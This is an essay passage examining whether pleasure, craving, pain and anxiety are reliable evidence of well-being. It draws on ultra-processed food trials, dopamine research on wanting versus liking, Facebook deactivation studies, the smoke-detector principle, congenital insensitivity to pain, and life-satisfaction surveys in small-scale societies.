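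### Trials of ultra-processed food

Nutrition researchers have tested some of these explanations with ultra-processed foods, industrial products such as packaged snacks, soft drinks and many ready meals. One early explanation of why people eat so much of them was that they are "hyperpalatable", meaning that they appeal unnaturally strongly to the senses, and that they do little to make people feel full. This explanation is similar to describing the foods as supernormal stimuli.

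In 2019, Kevin Hall and colleagues published a trial in which ten men and ten women lived for 28 days on a ward at the US National Institutes of Health. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on an unprocessed one, in random order. At each meal they could eat as much as they wanted for up to an hour. The researchers matched the two diets for calories offered and for protein, fat, carbohydrate, sugar, fibre and salt, according to *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis*, a reanalysis of the meals. The food was free and the researchers served it, so neither price nor convenience could explain a difference in how much people ate.

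People ate about 508 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet than on a comparison diet. According to *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes*, a review of trials, the extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat but not protein. Participants gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the comparison diet.

However, participants rated the two diets as equally pleasant. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing* concludes that the trial did not confirm hyperpalatability. It also notes that participants reported no difference in how filling the meals were, although they consumed far more energy on one diet than the other.

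Something other than pleasure may therefore explain much of the overeating. The researchers' diets had matching calories per gram only when drinks were included. *Toward a science-based classification of processed foods* reports that, without drinks, the ultra-processed food contained 1.36 calories per gram and the unprocessed food 1.09. Someone who ate the same weight of each would get about 25% more calories from the ultra-processed food, even if they found it no more attractive. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing* also points to eating speed, since people can eat soft food quickly. These explanations are compatible with some control over intake, and *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis* finds that people do respond to the calories in energy-rich meals.

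The trial does not support the claim that people ate more because they enjoyed the food more, but the ratings do not rule out a difference in pleasure. Twenty people are too few to reveal a small difference. Two weeks on each diet could also make the ratings more alike if people judge food against what they have recently been eating, as Rayo and Becker's moving scale would suggest.

Pleasure is still not a good guide to diet. The two diets were about equally pleasant but had opposite effects on weight, so someone choosing by pleasure alone would have had no reason to prefer either. The feeling of fullness was no better a guide. These signals failed because they were about the same for both diets, not because one diet exaggerated them. A hedonist could still have a reason to choose the unprocessed diet, because if it is just as enjoyable and leads to fewer illnesses later, it probably offers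 more pleasure over a lifetime.

Two trials published in 2025 suggest that the effect on eating varies. In one of them, UPDATE, 55 adults who were overweight or obese spent eight weeks on each of two diets that followed British nutritional guidelines, eating as much as they liked. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* reports that they lost about 2% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1% on ultra-processed food. Ultra-processed food therefore doesn't always make people gain weight, at least when its nutrients meet the guidelines.

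Preston and colleagues gave 43 young men an ultra-processed diet and an unprocessed diet for three weeks each while they lived at home. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* reports no significant difference in calorie intake between the two diets. The men lost weight on the unprocessed diet, and their weight did not change significantly on the ultra-processed one. This is weaker evidence about appetite than Hall's trial, because the researchers assigned some of the men to receive excess calories and had no objective check on what the men ate. The men also normally got about 51% of their calories from ultra-processed food, so the unprocessed diet, at 1%, was a bigger change for them than the ultra-processed diet, at 77%.

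Neither result provides much evidence about pleasure, because weight and calorie intake do not measure how much people enjoyed their food. Hall's ratings remain more relevant to that question.

### When "supernormal" is the right word

To show that a stimulus is supernormal, researchers have to identify the natural stimulus, measure how the response changes across its natural range, and then show that the response is stronger beyond that range. If we call a snack supernormal only because people buy a lot of it, we cannot then use the label to explain why they buy it.

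*Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* shows how hard it is to establish that a stimulus is supernormal. The researchers gave fish that live in empty snail shells a choice of printed replicas, some with features three standard deviations above the average. The most common pattern was a preference for the most exaggerated shells. But shells like these could still occur in nature, so the researchers left the test for supernormal stimuli to future studies with more extreme shells.

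Predictions that seem obvious can also fail. The loud begging of cuckoo chicks is a standard example of a natural supernormal stimulus. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* predicted that barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts, would bring more food when researchers played cuckoo calls to them. The parents did not bring more food, and males brought less.

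A proper test for food would vary one feature at a time, such as sweetness or the mixture of sugar and fat, from levels found in wild foods to levels found only in manufactured ones. Researchers would need to keep texture, calories per gram, price and familiarity as constant as possible. To show that the exaggerated version is also a trap, they would need to measure its effects on health or fitness.

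Studies of whether foods are supernormal stimuli would also have to measure how much people eat separately from how much they enjoy it, since a food could be supernormal in one respect and not the other. In Hall's trial, people ate more calories on one diet without rating it as more pleasant, so the trial could support at most a claim about how much people eat.

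## Wanting things more than they are liked

If people in Hall's trial ate more without enjoying the food more, what someone chooses may be a poor guide to what they enjoy. Psychologists distinguish wanting, the motivation to pursue something, from liking, the pleasure felt in having it. Either could be the reason people pursue something that does them no good. A smoker who still craves cigarettes but no longer enjoys them is misled by the craving, while the lack of pleasure is accurate enough. A dog that drinks antifreeze because it tastes sweet is misled by the pleasure itself.

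### Rats that liked sugar but did not want it

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they believed this too, until experiments on rats changed their minds.

The experiments used facial expressions to measure liking. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats react similarly. An experimenter can put a solution directly into a rat's mouth to see how the rat reacts to food it would not have sought out.

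When researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in two of the brain's main reward areas, rats stopped eating, drinking or seeking any other reward. But they still licked their lips normally at a sweet solution. After they were trained to dislike the taste, they gaped at it instead, so the lip-licking was not just a fixed reflex. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but they showed no more signs of liking it.

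Lip-licking is only indirect evidence of pleasure, but people can say what they feel. In several human studies, suppressing dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted a reward, but not how much they liked it. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them. Some Parkinson's drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop or binge on food. Other patients crave far more of the drug L-Dopa than their doctors prescribe, and sometimes visit several neurologists to get it, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

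### How drugs increase wanting

Robinson and Berridge based their 1993 theory of addiction on this distinction. Repeated drug use, especially in binges separated by breaks, can make a vulnerable person's dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. This change, called sensitisation, can last for years. It increases wanting but not liking, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, even if they expect little pleasure.

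Craving depends on the situation. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving during a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to smoke. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) treats wanting as something the brain generates afresh each time it meets a cue, based on what it has learned and its current state. Stress can therefore intensify a craving without any new learning.

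One study that Robinson and Berridge cite followed drinkers for ten years. Those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or a second button for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

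Robinson and Berridge think there is now a consensus that dopamine's main role in reward is to produce wanting, but they are defending their own theory, and they quote prominent addiction researchers who still write as if losing dopamine meant losing pleasure. Some of these researchers think that people with addictions take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal and other distress. If so, the distress may be an accurate sign that the drug will bring relief within the hour, though a bad guide to the coming year. Many people plainly do take drugs to escape distress, but cocaine is addictive even though its withdrawal symptoms are fairly mild.

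Researchers also disagree about how often wanting and liking separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) accepts that they can, but holds that wanting normally depends on how rewarding something is. On this view, they separate mostly when drugs or disease interfere with dopamine. If that is right, what people want is usually decent evidence of what they will enjoy.

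Carruthers links wanting and liking more closely, arguing that to desire something is to represent it as pleasant. A craving that exceeds the enjoyment would then be a false forecast of pleasure. This fits someone who longs for a cigarette and is disappointed by it. It is harder to apply to the cocaine users, who thought the button was worthless, unless the forecast was unconscious.

### Prediction error and Redish's model

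Dopamine also has a role in learning. If a monkey gets juice unexpectedly, its dopamine neurons fire. Once it has learned that a light comes before the juice, they fire at the light instead of the juice. If the juice then fails to arrive, their firing drops below its usual rate. *Addiction as a disorder of belief* concludes that these neurons track reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected.

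*Dopaminergic Modulation of Synaptic Plasticity* gives the formula as

δ(*t*) = *γ*<sup>*d*</sup>[*R*(*t*) + *V*(*t*)] − *V*(*t* − 1).

Here *R*(*t*) is the reward the animal has just received, *V*(*t*) is the value of what it can now expect, and *V*(*t* − 1) is what it expected a moment ago. The factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of rewards that come after a delay, *d*. The animal then changes its earlier estimate by a fraction, *α*, of the error, as Greene's rat does in the maze.

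If a cue leads immediately to a single reward, the error is *R* − *V*. It shrinks towards zero as the animal learns what to expect, and learning then stops.

Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that addictive drugs prevent learning from stopping. They raise dopamine chemically, so the brain gets a "better than expected" signal even when the drug does exactly what the user expected. If *D* is the drug's direct contribution, the error becomes the larger of two numbers:

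δ = max(*R* − *V* + *D*, *D*).

The error never falls below *D*, however high the expectation. The table sets *α* to ½ and compares sugar worth 10 with a drug that is also worth 10 but has a *D* of 2.

| Times taken | Learned value of sugar | Learned value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 27.5 |

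From the fourth dose onwards, the error stays at 2 and the value rises by 1 each time. With an ordinary reward worth 12, the value would have levelled off at 12. Because choices follow learned value, the drug will eventually be chosen over any alternative, even though each dose is no better than the first.

Several of this explanation's predictions have failed. One is that drugs should not produce "blocking". If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and a tone then starts to accompany the light, the rat learns little about the tone because the food is no longer a surprise. In Redish's model a drug is always a surprise, so blocking should not occur with drugs, but it does. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) revised the model to allow for this, partly by adding a threshold for reward that rises with long-term drug use.

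The model also implies that a drug's learned value can't fall while the animal keeps taking it. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, and later researchers cite the experiment as evidence that animals press a lever less when the dose is smaller than expected.

*Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (Lehmann, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested the central prediction that dopamine neurons come to respond more to drug cues than to other cues. The researchers taught rats that one tone meant sugar, another meant an infusion of the opioid remifentanil, and a third meant nothing. The 21 dopamine neurons they compared responded about equally to the sugar and opioid tones, although the rats later worked harder for the opioid. Neurons in rats that had received the opioid also responded more strongly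 to the sugar tone and even the meaningless tone than neurons in rats that had not. So the drug seems to have made the dopamine system more reactive in general. This fits sensitisation better than it fits Redish's model, but it doesn't explain why addicted people want their drug in particular.

Gambling is another difficulty because, as *Disordered gambling* points out, people become addicted to it without taking a drug that raises dopamine. Uncertainty may have an effect similar to that of such a drug. Robinson and Berridge report that a cue followed by a reward half the time attracts rats more than one that always is. *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) later took a broader view than Redish's earlier work, treating addiction as a failure of decision-making.

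### Brain stimulation

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send an electric current into certain parts of their brains. The pressing showed only that the rats were motivated to repeat the stimulation, although these areas became known as "pleasure centres".

Rats normally avoid a metal rod after it has given them one or two mild shocks. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, researchers used light to activate cells in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, whenever rats came near the rod. These rats kept returning to touch it, and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the shocks apparently remained unpleasant. Anyone who only counted touches would have concluded that the rats enjoyed them. When the researchers paired the same stimulation with either sugar or cocaine, the rats pursued the paired reward and ignored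 the other.

There are few human cases, and most are old. In 1972, Charles Moan and Robert Heath described a psychiatric patient, known as B-19, who pressed a button to stimulate his own brain more than 1,000 times in a session. They wrote that he felt euphoric and protested when they disconnected him. His pressing and protests are good evidence that he wanted the stimulation. The evidence that he enjoyed it is weaker, because it depends on their description of one patient. They also expected the stimulation to produce pleasure, which they were using to try to change his sexual orientation in an unethical study.

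In 1986, doctors described a woman whose electrode, implanted for chronic pain, also gave her erotic sensations. At times she used it all day and neglected her family. She sometimes begged relatives to limit her access to it, but soon demanded it back. The stimulation apparently gave her pleasure, but that alone doesn't explain why she kept using a device she had asked others to take away.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

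Social media is a useful test of whether people's choices diverge from their well-being in ordinary life, without drugs or electrodes. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) studied about 1,600 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections. The median user asked for about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. People paid to do so spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. Their reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another). Afterwards they used Facebook less and put a lower price on it, though most still valued it.

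Before the 2020 presidential election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. The participants were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for $25 a week. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to deactivate for six weeks, and the rest $25 to deactivate for one. After the election, they asked participants how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

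Leaving Facebook improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. On average, the effects were equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". By comparison, psychological treatments such as mindfulness training improve well-being by about 0.27 standard deviations on average.

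These effects are small, and they come from leaving one platform rather than giving up social media altogether. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. The study included less than 1% of the people it invited, and participants knew they were being paid to stay away, which could have influenced their answers. Seven earlier trials found a larger average effect, about 0.11 standard deviations, but had far fewer participants.

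People ask for money to give up Facebook, and then feel slightly better without it. They may want Facebook more than they like it, or the payment may reflect things that a question about mood doesn't measure. In the 2018 study, people who left Facebook knew less about the news, and someone may reasonably accept a slightly worse mood in exchange for being well informed. On a desire theory of well-being, or an objective list theory that includes knowledge, that person might be better off with Facebook.

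*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) summarises the paper's experiments with American college students. TikTok users valued four weeks of access at $55 on average, but they would have paid $24 to have it switched off for everyone on campus, including themselves. Fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using a platform they wished did not exist. If everyone else is on TikTok, joining may be a student's best choice, so TikTok's existence can make a student worse off even if nothing has gone wrong with wanting or liking.

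### Choice and pleasure

If people do choose badly, it may not be because their pleasure misleads them. Suppose a man opens Facebook forty times a day, enjoys two of those visits, and feels better after a month without it. His enjoyment was a fairly good guide, and he should have paid more attention to it. Another man might enjoy every visit and feel just as much better after a month away, in which case his pleasure misled him about his overall mood. Records of how often the men use the app, or the price they put on it, would not distinguish them, and neither Facebook study measured how much people enjoyed each visit. The same problem would arise in studying time spent talking to an AI system.

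The argument for distrusting feelings applies to affective signals in general, including cravings. Evidence from addiction supports distrusting cravings, but it can't simply be extended to pleasure. When someone has come to want something more than they like it, their lack of enjoyment may be a more trustworthy signal than their craving.

Robinson and Berridge's theory allows for drugs, such as heroin and morphine, that are intensely liked as well as wanted. It requires only that wanting grows more than liking, and they accept that many people with addictions enjoy their drugs as much as ever. But they deny that pleasure makes drug use compulsive. In one experiment, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine so small that they mistook it for a placebo, but would not work for an actual placebo. Intense pleasure does not always lead to addiction either, since only 25–40% of people who try heroin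 become addicted.

This defends the theory of addiction, but it doesn't show that the pleasure of heroin is a good sign of anything. A first injection can feel wonderful when nothing in the person's life has improved, so if pleasure is supposed to indicate some further good, it fails here even for someone who never takes heroin again. Whether such pleasure is valuable in itself is a separate question. But heroin acts directly on the receptors that respond to the brain's own opioids, without the person having to see, taste or achieve anything, so this case is weak evidence about the pleasures of food or company, which still depend on what is happening in the world.

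## Pain and anxiety as alarms

Pain and anxiety, like the pleasures of food and company, usually depend on what is happening in the world. But they often occur when nothing harmful is happening. People panic in supermarkets, and some have back pain for years without any injury a doctor can find. Natural selection can favour an alarm that is usually wrong, even in the environment where it evolved, so these false alarms don't necessarily occur because the world has become safer.

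### The smoke-detector principle

People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast because they could die if it stayed silent in a fire. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the same explanation for many false alarms in the body's defences, such as panic, pain and vomiting.

Suppose that someone hears a rustle that could be a lion. Running away costs *C*, whether or not there is a lion. Staying costs nothing if there is no lion and *L* if there is one. If the probability of a lion is *p*, staying costs *pL* on average, so it is better to run whenever *pL* is greater than *C*, which means whenever

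*p* > *C*/*L*.

In Nesse's example, running from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. If an attack is instead 1,000 times as harmful as an escape, the threshold falls to one in 1,000. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false, and the 1,000 escapes together do as much harm as the one attack they prevent.

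The share of false alarms is this high only for cues at the threshold. A good alarm also responds to stronger cues, which are more often real, so its overall share of false alarms is lower. Suppose a person runs from 900 faint rustles, each with a 2 in 1,000 chance of being a lion, and from 100 growls, each with a 50% chance. About 52 of these 1,000 alarms will be real, so about 95% will be false. The formula also assumes that running gives complete protection. If running prevented only half the loss, the threshold would double to one in 500. An animal that can tell lions from wind more easily can also have fewer false alarms without being less safe.

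An alarm that is usually false can still be good evidence that danger has increased. If the chance of a lion is normally one in 100,000 and a rustle raises it to one in 1,000, the fear that follows is a sign that a lion is a hundred times more likely than usual, but it is still a poor reason to believe that one is there.

The formula includes only harm to fitness, so the unpleasantness of fear counts only if it affects survival or reproduction. It may matter much more for the person's well-being. If we add 9 to the harm of each alarm for the distress it causes, and leave the loss at 1,000, the threshold rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Alarms at probabilities between those two figures are good for fitness but bad for well-being, and this would also have been true in the ancestral environment.

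### When the danger becomes rarer

The table shows what happens over 10,000 occurrences of a cue if the danger it signals becomes rarer but people respond as before. In this example, each response causes a loss of 1 and prevents a loss of 1,000 when the danger is real.

| Chance that the danger is real | False alarms | Cost of always responding | Cost of never responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
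| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 10,000 | 1,000 |

When the chance falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000, a response that used to save 90,000 begins to waste 9,000, but the share of false alarms hardly changes. Almost all fears would come to nothing in either environment, so it is not evidence of mismatch that most modern worries are groundless. Showing a mismatch requires estimating how common the danger is now, how bad it would be and how much is lost by responding.

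Learning may not correct an overly anxious response, because someone who always runs from a possible lion never finds out whether there was one. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2016) models individuals who have to learn which cues mean danger. Even with the best possible learning rule, some who have bad luck early on become very cautious and stop collecting the evidence that would reassure them. They end up too anxious for their surroundings, even though these have not changed.

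There is some evidence that anxiety is still useful. Meacham and Bergstrom cite studies in which the people least prone to anxiety had worse long-term survival than people in the middle of the range, partly because more of them died in accidents as young adults. These are correlations, and unanxious people may differ from others in other ways that affect survival. About 15% of people have an anxiety disorder at some point in their lives. Both findings could be true if moderate anxiety is worth having and many people have far more than that.

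### People who cannot feel pain

The best evidence that pain is useful comes from people born without it. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes six children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. They could feel touch, warmth, tickling and pressure, and their parents, teachers and doctors considered their intelligence normal. All six had injured their lips or tongue by biting them, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had had fractures or bone infections, which adults discovered only later because the child was limping or not using a limb.

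The researchers first heard of the condition through a boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as street theatre. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off the roof of a house.

The six children had mutations that disabled a gene called *SCN9A*, which pain-sensing nerve cells need to fire. Mutations in other genes can also cause the condition. GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* estimates that about one person in a million has some form of it, and describes severe joint damage as almost universal. Some of this damage comes from sitting or standing still for too long. *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* (Nesse and Schulkin, 2019) explains that people normally make small movements that relieve their joints and skin, and that people without pain are less motivated to make them.

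Some statistics on these patients exaggerate the effects of not feeling pain. *Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* reviews 181 people with a form of the condition that also prevents sweating. Of these, 64% had fractures or deformed joints, but 75% had an intellectual disability, which could also lead to injuries. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* (2026) mentions earlier estimates that nearly 20% of children with this form died before the age of three, but people who cannot sweat can die of overheating. Cox and colleagues studied only six children, but these children are better evidence because they had serious injuries even though they sweated normally and had no intellectual disability.

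Knowing what should hurt does not seem to protect people as well as feeling pain does. The older children in the Pakistani families knew what should hurt, and would act as if in pain after a football tackle. *Understanding the genetic basis of congenital insensitivity to pain* (Drissi, Woods and Woods, 2020) reports that children with the condition learn to say "ow" in their first ten years but do not learn to avoid what injures them. Boys in particular often fail to learn what is dangerous, but women with the condition tend to be cautious, so some people do eventually learn to protect themselves without feeling pain.

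### Damage without pain, and pain without damage

Although a complete lack of pain is disastrous, ordinary pain can be a poor guide to the state of the body. Back pain is the best-studied example. *Systematic literature review of imaging features of spinal degeneration in asymptomatic populations* (2015) collected studies that had scanned the spines of people without back pain. *Diagnostic evidence in suspected discogenic low back pain* (2026) reports that the share with degenerated discs rose from about 37% at age 20 to 96% at age 80, and the share with bulging discs from 30% to 84%. *Re-examining the Disc-Centric Interpretation of Chronic Low Back Pain* (2026) describes an earlier study that found disc abnormalities in 24% of 300 people who had no symptoms.

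Disc degeneration is still associated with back pain. In *MRI Findings of Disc Degeneration*, Brinjikji, Diehn and colleagues (2015) compared people aged 50 or younger with and without back pain, and found that the odds of having a degenerated disc were about 2.2 times as high in those with pain. If 60% of pain-free people of a certain age had a degenerated disc, the corresponding figure for people in pain would be about 77%. Degeneration would then be somewhat more common in people with pain, but most people without pain would have it too.

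A degenerated disc may also be a poor test of whether pain detects injury. If disc changes are a normal part of ageing, like grey hair, and resting the back would not prevent them, pain would serve no purpose, and its absence would not be a failure. Scans showing worn discs in healthy people are therefore better evidence that worn discs are often harmless than that pain misses serious injuries.

Pain without damage is also common. In *The Function of Pain*, Casser cites research reporting that in most cases of lower back pain, even extensive examination finds no damage that could explain it. Some injuries also keep hurting after they have healed.

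In 2017, the International Association for the Study of Pain, whose definitions most researchers use, introduced the term "nociplastic pain" for some pains of this kind. Nociceptive pain comes from actual or threatened damage to tissue, as in a burn, and neuropathic pain comes from damage or disease in the nerves that carry bodily sensation. In nociplastic pain, there is no clear evidence of either, and the nervous system seems to have changed how it processes signals. The usual example is fibromyalgia, in which people have widespread pain and even light pressure may hurt. Many specialists now think these kinds of pain overlap, so someone with an arthritic knee can have nociplastic pain as well.

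Nociplastic pain is as real to the person as any other pain, but doctors cannot directly measure the supposed change in a patient's nervous system. They infer it from the pattern of pain and sensitivity, and from the lack of a sufficient explanation in the tissues or nerves. Some patients may therefore have damage that nobody has found. The category supports the view that pain can persist without damage, but it can't show how often this happens.

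### Does pain have the function of informing?

Casser argues that informing us about damage was never pain's main function, so it is a mistake to think of pain as a faulty source of that information. Casser starts with injuries that do not hurt. During the Second World War, Henry Beecher found that only about one in three badly wounded soldiers arriving at a field hospital at Anzio, in Italy, asked for morphine. Most of the others said they had little or no pain, although they were not in shock and knew they were wounded. Most Israeli soldiers who lost limbs in the Yom Kippur War described the injury as painless at first, and for some the pain took up to nine hours to begin.

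Mechanisms in the nervous system can block signals of damage before they reach the brain, or amplify them. Tye, who thinks pain represents damage, has replied that these mechanisms only control how much information gets through. All the senses do something similar. If you stare at one point in a picture, for example, the rest of it may fade, because the eye stops responding to what does not change.

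Casser answers that the other senses filter out old or irrelevant information, while the pain system can block information that is both new and important. A soldier with a broken leg, for example, may feel no pain and keep fighting. If vision worked this way, people would sometimes go blind just when there was something important to see. Casser accepts that an unreliable system can still have the function of informing, but argues that a system with that function should not have mechanisms for withholding information.

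But information is useful only when an animal can act on it. A soldier under fire cannot rest a broken leg, and pain might slow his escape. If the pain begins only once he is safe, he gets the information when he can use it. This explanation works less well for a soldier who makes the injury worse because he does not know about it.

Another reply is that pain indicates a present need to protect part of the body, rather than damage itself. While escape matters more than rest, the leg's need for protection is outweighed, so the lack of pain may be accurate. Pain around a healing wound also fits, since the area still needs protection after the original injury is over. However, a signal that a body part needs protecting now is very close to a command to protect it, so this reply removes much of the difference between the two sides in the dispute over what pain represents.

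Casser also doubts that pain first evolved to inform and later took on other functions. Casser argues that nobody has produced evidence for this, and that many kinds of animals, from mammals and fish to arthropods, can suppress signals of damage. Some of the mechanisms that suppress these signals may be half a billion years old. If they are as old as pain itself, pain may never have been primarily a source of information. Casser admits that this is not conclusive, because early animals could have benefited from the information whenever the signals were not blocked.

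The children who cannot feel pain are evidence for both sides. Some know what is dangerous and do it anyway, which suggests that much of pain's value comes from making people act. But others walk on broken bones because they don't know the bones are broken, so they also lack information. Even if Casser is right about pain's function, pain can still be evidence of damage, just as an order to leave a building can be evidence of a fire. Pain is better evidence in a quiet room than on a battlefield, where the nervous system is more likely to block it.

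### Why a pain may be useless

A useless pain can be a false alarm that the pain system is designed to produce, a result of a changed environment, or a malfunction. Only pains that result from a changed environment support the argument that feelings become poor evidence of value when conditions change.

Designed over-caution is a good explanation of many brief pains and fears. A person who jumps at a harmless noise today would have done the same 50,000 years ago. Over-caution is a less convincing explanation of pain that lasts for years. The principle applies only when the response does little harm compared with the loss it prevents, and being unable to work, sleep or play with one's children for years is a serious harm.

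The clearest malfunctions are genetic. Some mutations in the gene *SCN9A* make the sodium channel it encodes overactive, causing attacks of severe burning pain after mild warmth or moderate exercise. These attacks would be just as useless to foragers, so they don't result from a change in environment.

Nesse and Schulkin describe how a useful mechanism might go wrong. An injured area becomes more sensitive, which discourages movement while it heals. Repeated pain can lower the threshold for further pain, which may help in a dangerous place. But a lower threshold makes pain more frequent, which can lower the threshold again. They speculate that other mechanisms normally stop this cycle, and that chronic pain may develop when those mechanisms fail. *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens* (2025) notes that many kinds of animals can adjust their sensitivity to pain, which suggests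 that the ability is useful even if it sometimes does harm.

Modern life could have made pain less useful in several ways. People sit more and walk less, which may contribute to back pain. They get fewer everyday cuts and bruises, which might affect how sensitive they are to pain. Women have many more menstrual cycles than their ancestors did, which might help explain chronic pelvic pain. Painkillers are another possible cause, since in rats, repeated doses of morphine prolong pain after surgery. In that case, environmental change and malfunction would overlap as explanations, because a new feature of the environment would be causing the malfunction.

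However, Nesse and Schulkin note that back and joint pain are common everywhere, and they call for studies of chronic pain among hunter-gatherers. The case for mismatch would be stronger if chronic pain were much rarer in these groups, but over-caution or malfunction would be the better explanation if it were equally common. Until researchers have such data, the frequency of useless pain only weakly supports the argument from environmental change.

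### Silencing an alarm

If most alarms are false, it should usually be safe to suppress them. Nesse uses this to explain why doctors can so often relieve pain, fever, cough and anxiety without harming the patient. But a drug that blocks every alarm also blocks the real ones. In Nesse's example, a patient who takes too much cough medicine after surgery develops pneumonia because they don't cough enough to clear their lungs.

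A good record with such a drug can be misleading. Suppose that one alarm in 100 is real, each false alarm does 1 unit of harm, and missing a real one does 1,000. Someone who suppresses every alarm will probably not miss a real one in the first 50, but in the long run will suffer about ten times as much harm as they avoid.

Nesse and Schulkin also report that people with osteoarthritis who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to damage their joints faster. This may be because they put more weight on a joint that no longer hurts, although the drugs could also affect the joint directly.

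An alarm is safer to suppress once it is known to be false. A doctor who has ruled out a fracture or an infection can treat the patient's pain with less risk. Relieving pain removes little or no protection if the cause is a malfunction, such as an overactive sodium channel, or if the danger has become very rare. But a false alarm from a system working as designed feels the same as a real one, so someone with sudden chest pain should have it checked even though it will often turn out to be harmless.

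## Reported happiness across human environments

A craving, taste or pain can mislead people without making them unhappy overall. But if new environments disturbed human feelings more generally, surveys of mood and satisfaction might show it. The expected results depend on how feelings were disturbed.

Modern life might make people feel worse because things that used to make them feel good, such as the constant company of people they know, are now scarcer. If so, foragers and small farming communities should report more happiness than city dwellers in rich countries. Happiness might instead have lost its connection with people's circumstances, as the sweetness of a diet drink has lost its connection with calories. Reports would then vary from person to person but have little to do with health, work or income. A third possibility is that happiness still depends on a benchmark that moves with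 circumstances, as in Rayo and Becker's model. People in very different environments should then report similar levels of happiness, and changes in circumstances should affect happiness mostly while they are new. Similar levels would not be evidence of mismatch, since the benchmark would have moved in ancestral environments too.

### Small-scale societies

For *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024) interviewed 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries. Most lived by farming, fishing, herding or foraging, and only 64% of their households received any cash during the study. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their satisfaction with their lives 6.8 on average. Site averages ranged from 5.1 among farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, to 8.6 in the western highlands of Guatemala. By comparison, in the Gallup World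 Poll figures published in 2022, no country with an income below $4,500 a person averaged more than 5.5, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7.

Part of this contrast comes from how the question is worded. Gallup asks people to imagine a ladder with the best possible life at the top and the worst at the bottom, and to say which step they are on. The ladder may lead them to think about wealth and rank. The World Values Survey, like Galbraith and colleagues, asks about satisfaction instead. In its latest round, averages were about one point higher than Gallup's for the same countries and had no significant relationship with national income. The villagers' answers are therefore less unusual than a comparison with Gallup's results suggests.

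They are also weak evidence that ancestral conditions make people happier. The researchers chose the sites to study climate change, and many of the people there are farmers or herders. The Tsimane of Bolivia, who have active lives and unusually healthy arteries, averaged only 6.3. Household wealth explained about 5% of the variation between individuals, while wealth and village together explained 35%. Something about the villages other than wealth evidently mattered, but the study did not identify it. *Happy just because*, another comparison, found that people in three Indigenous societies rated their satisfaction only slightly above neutral.

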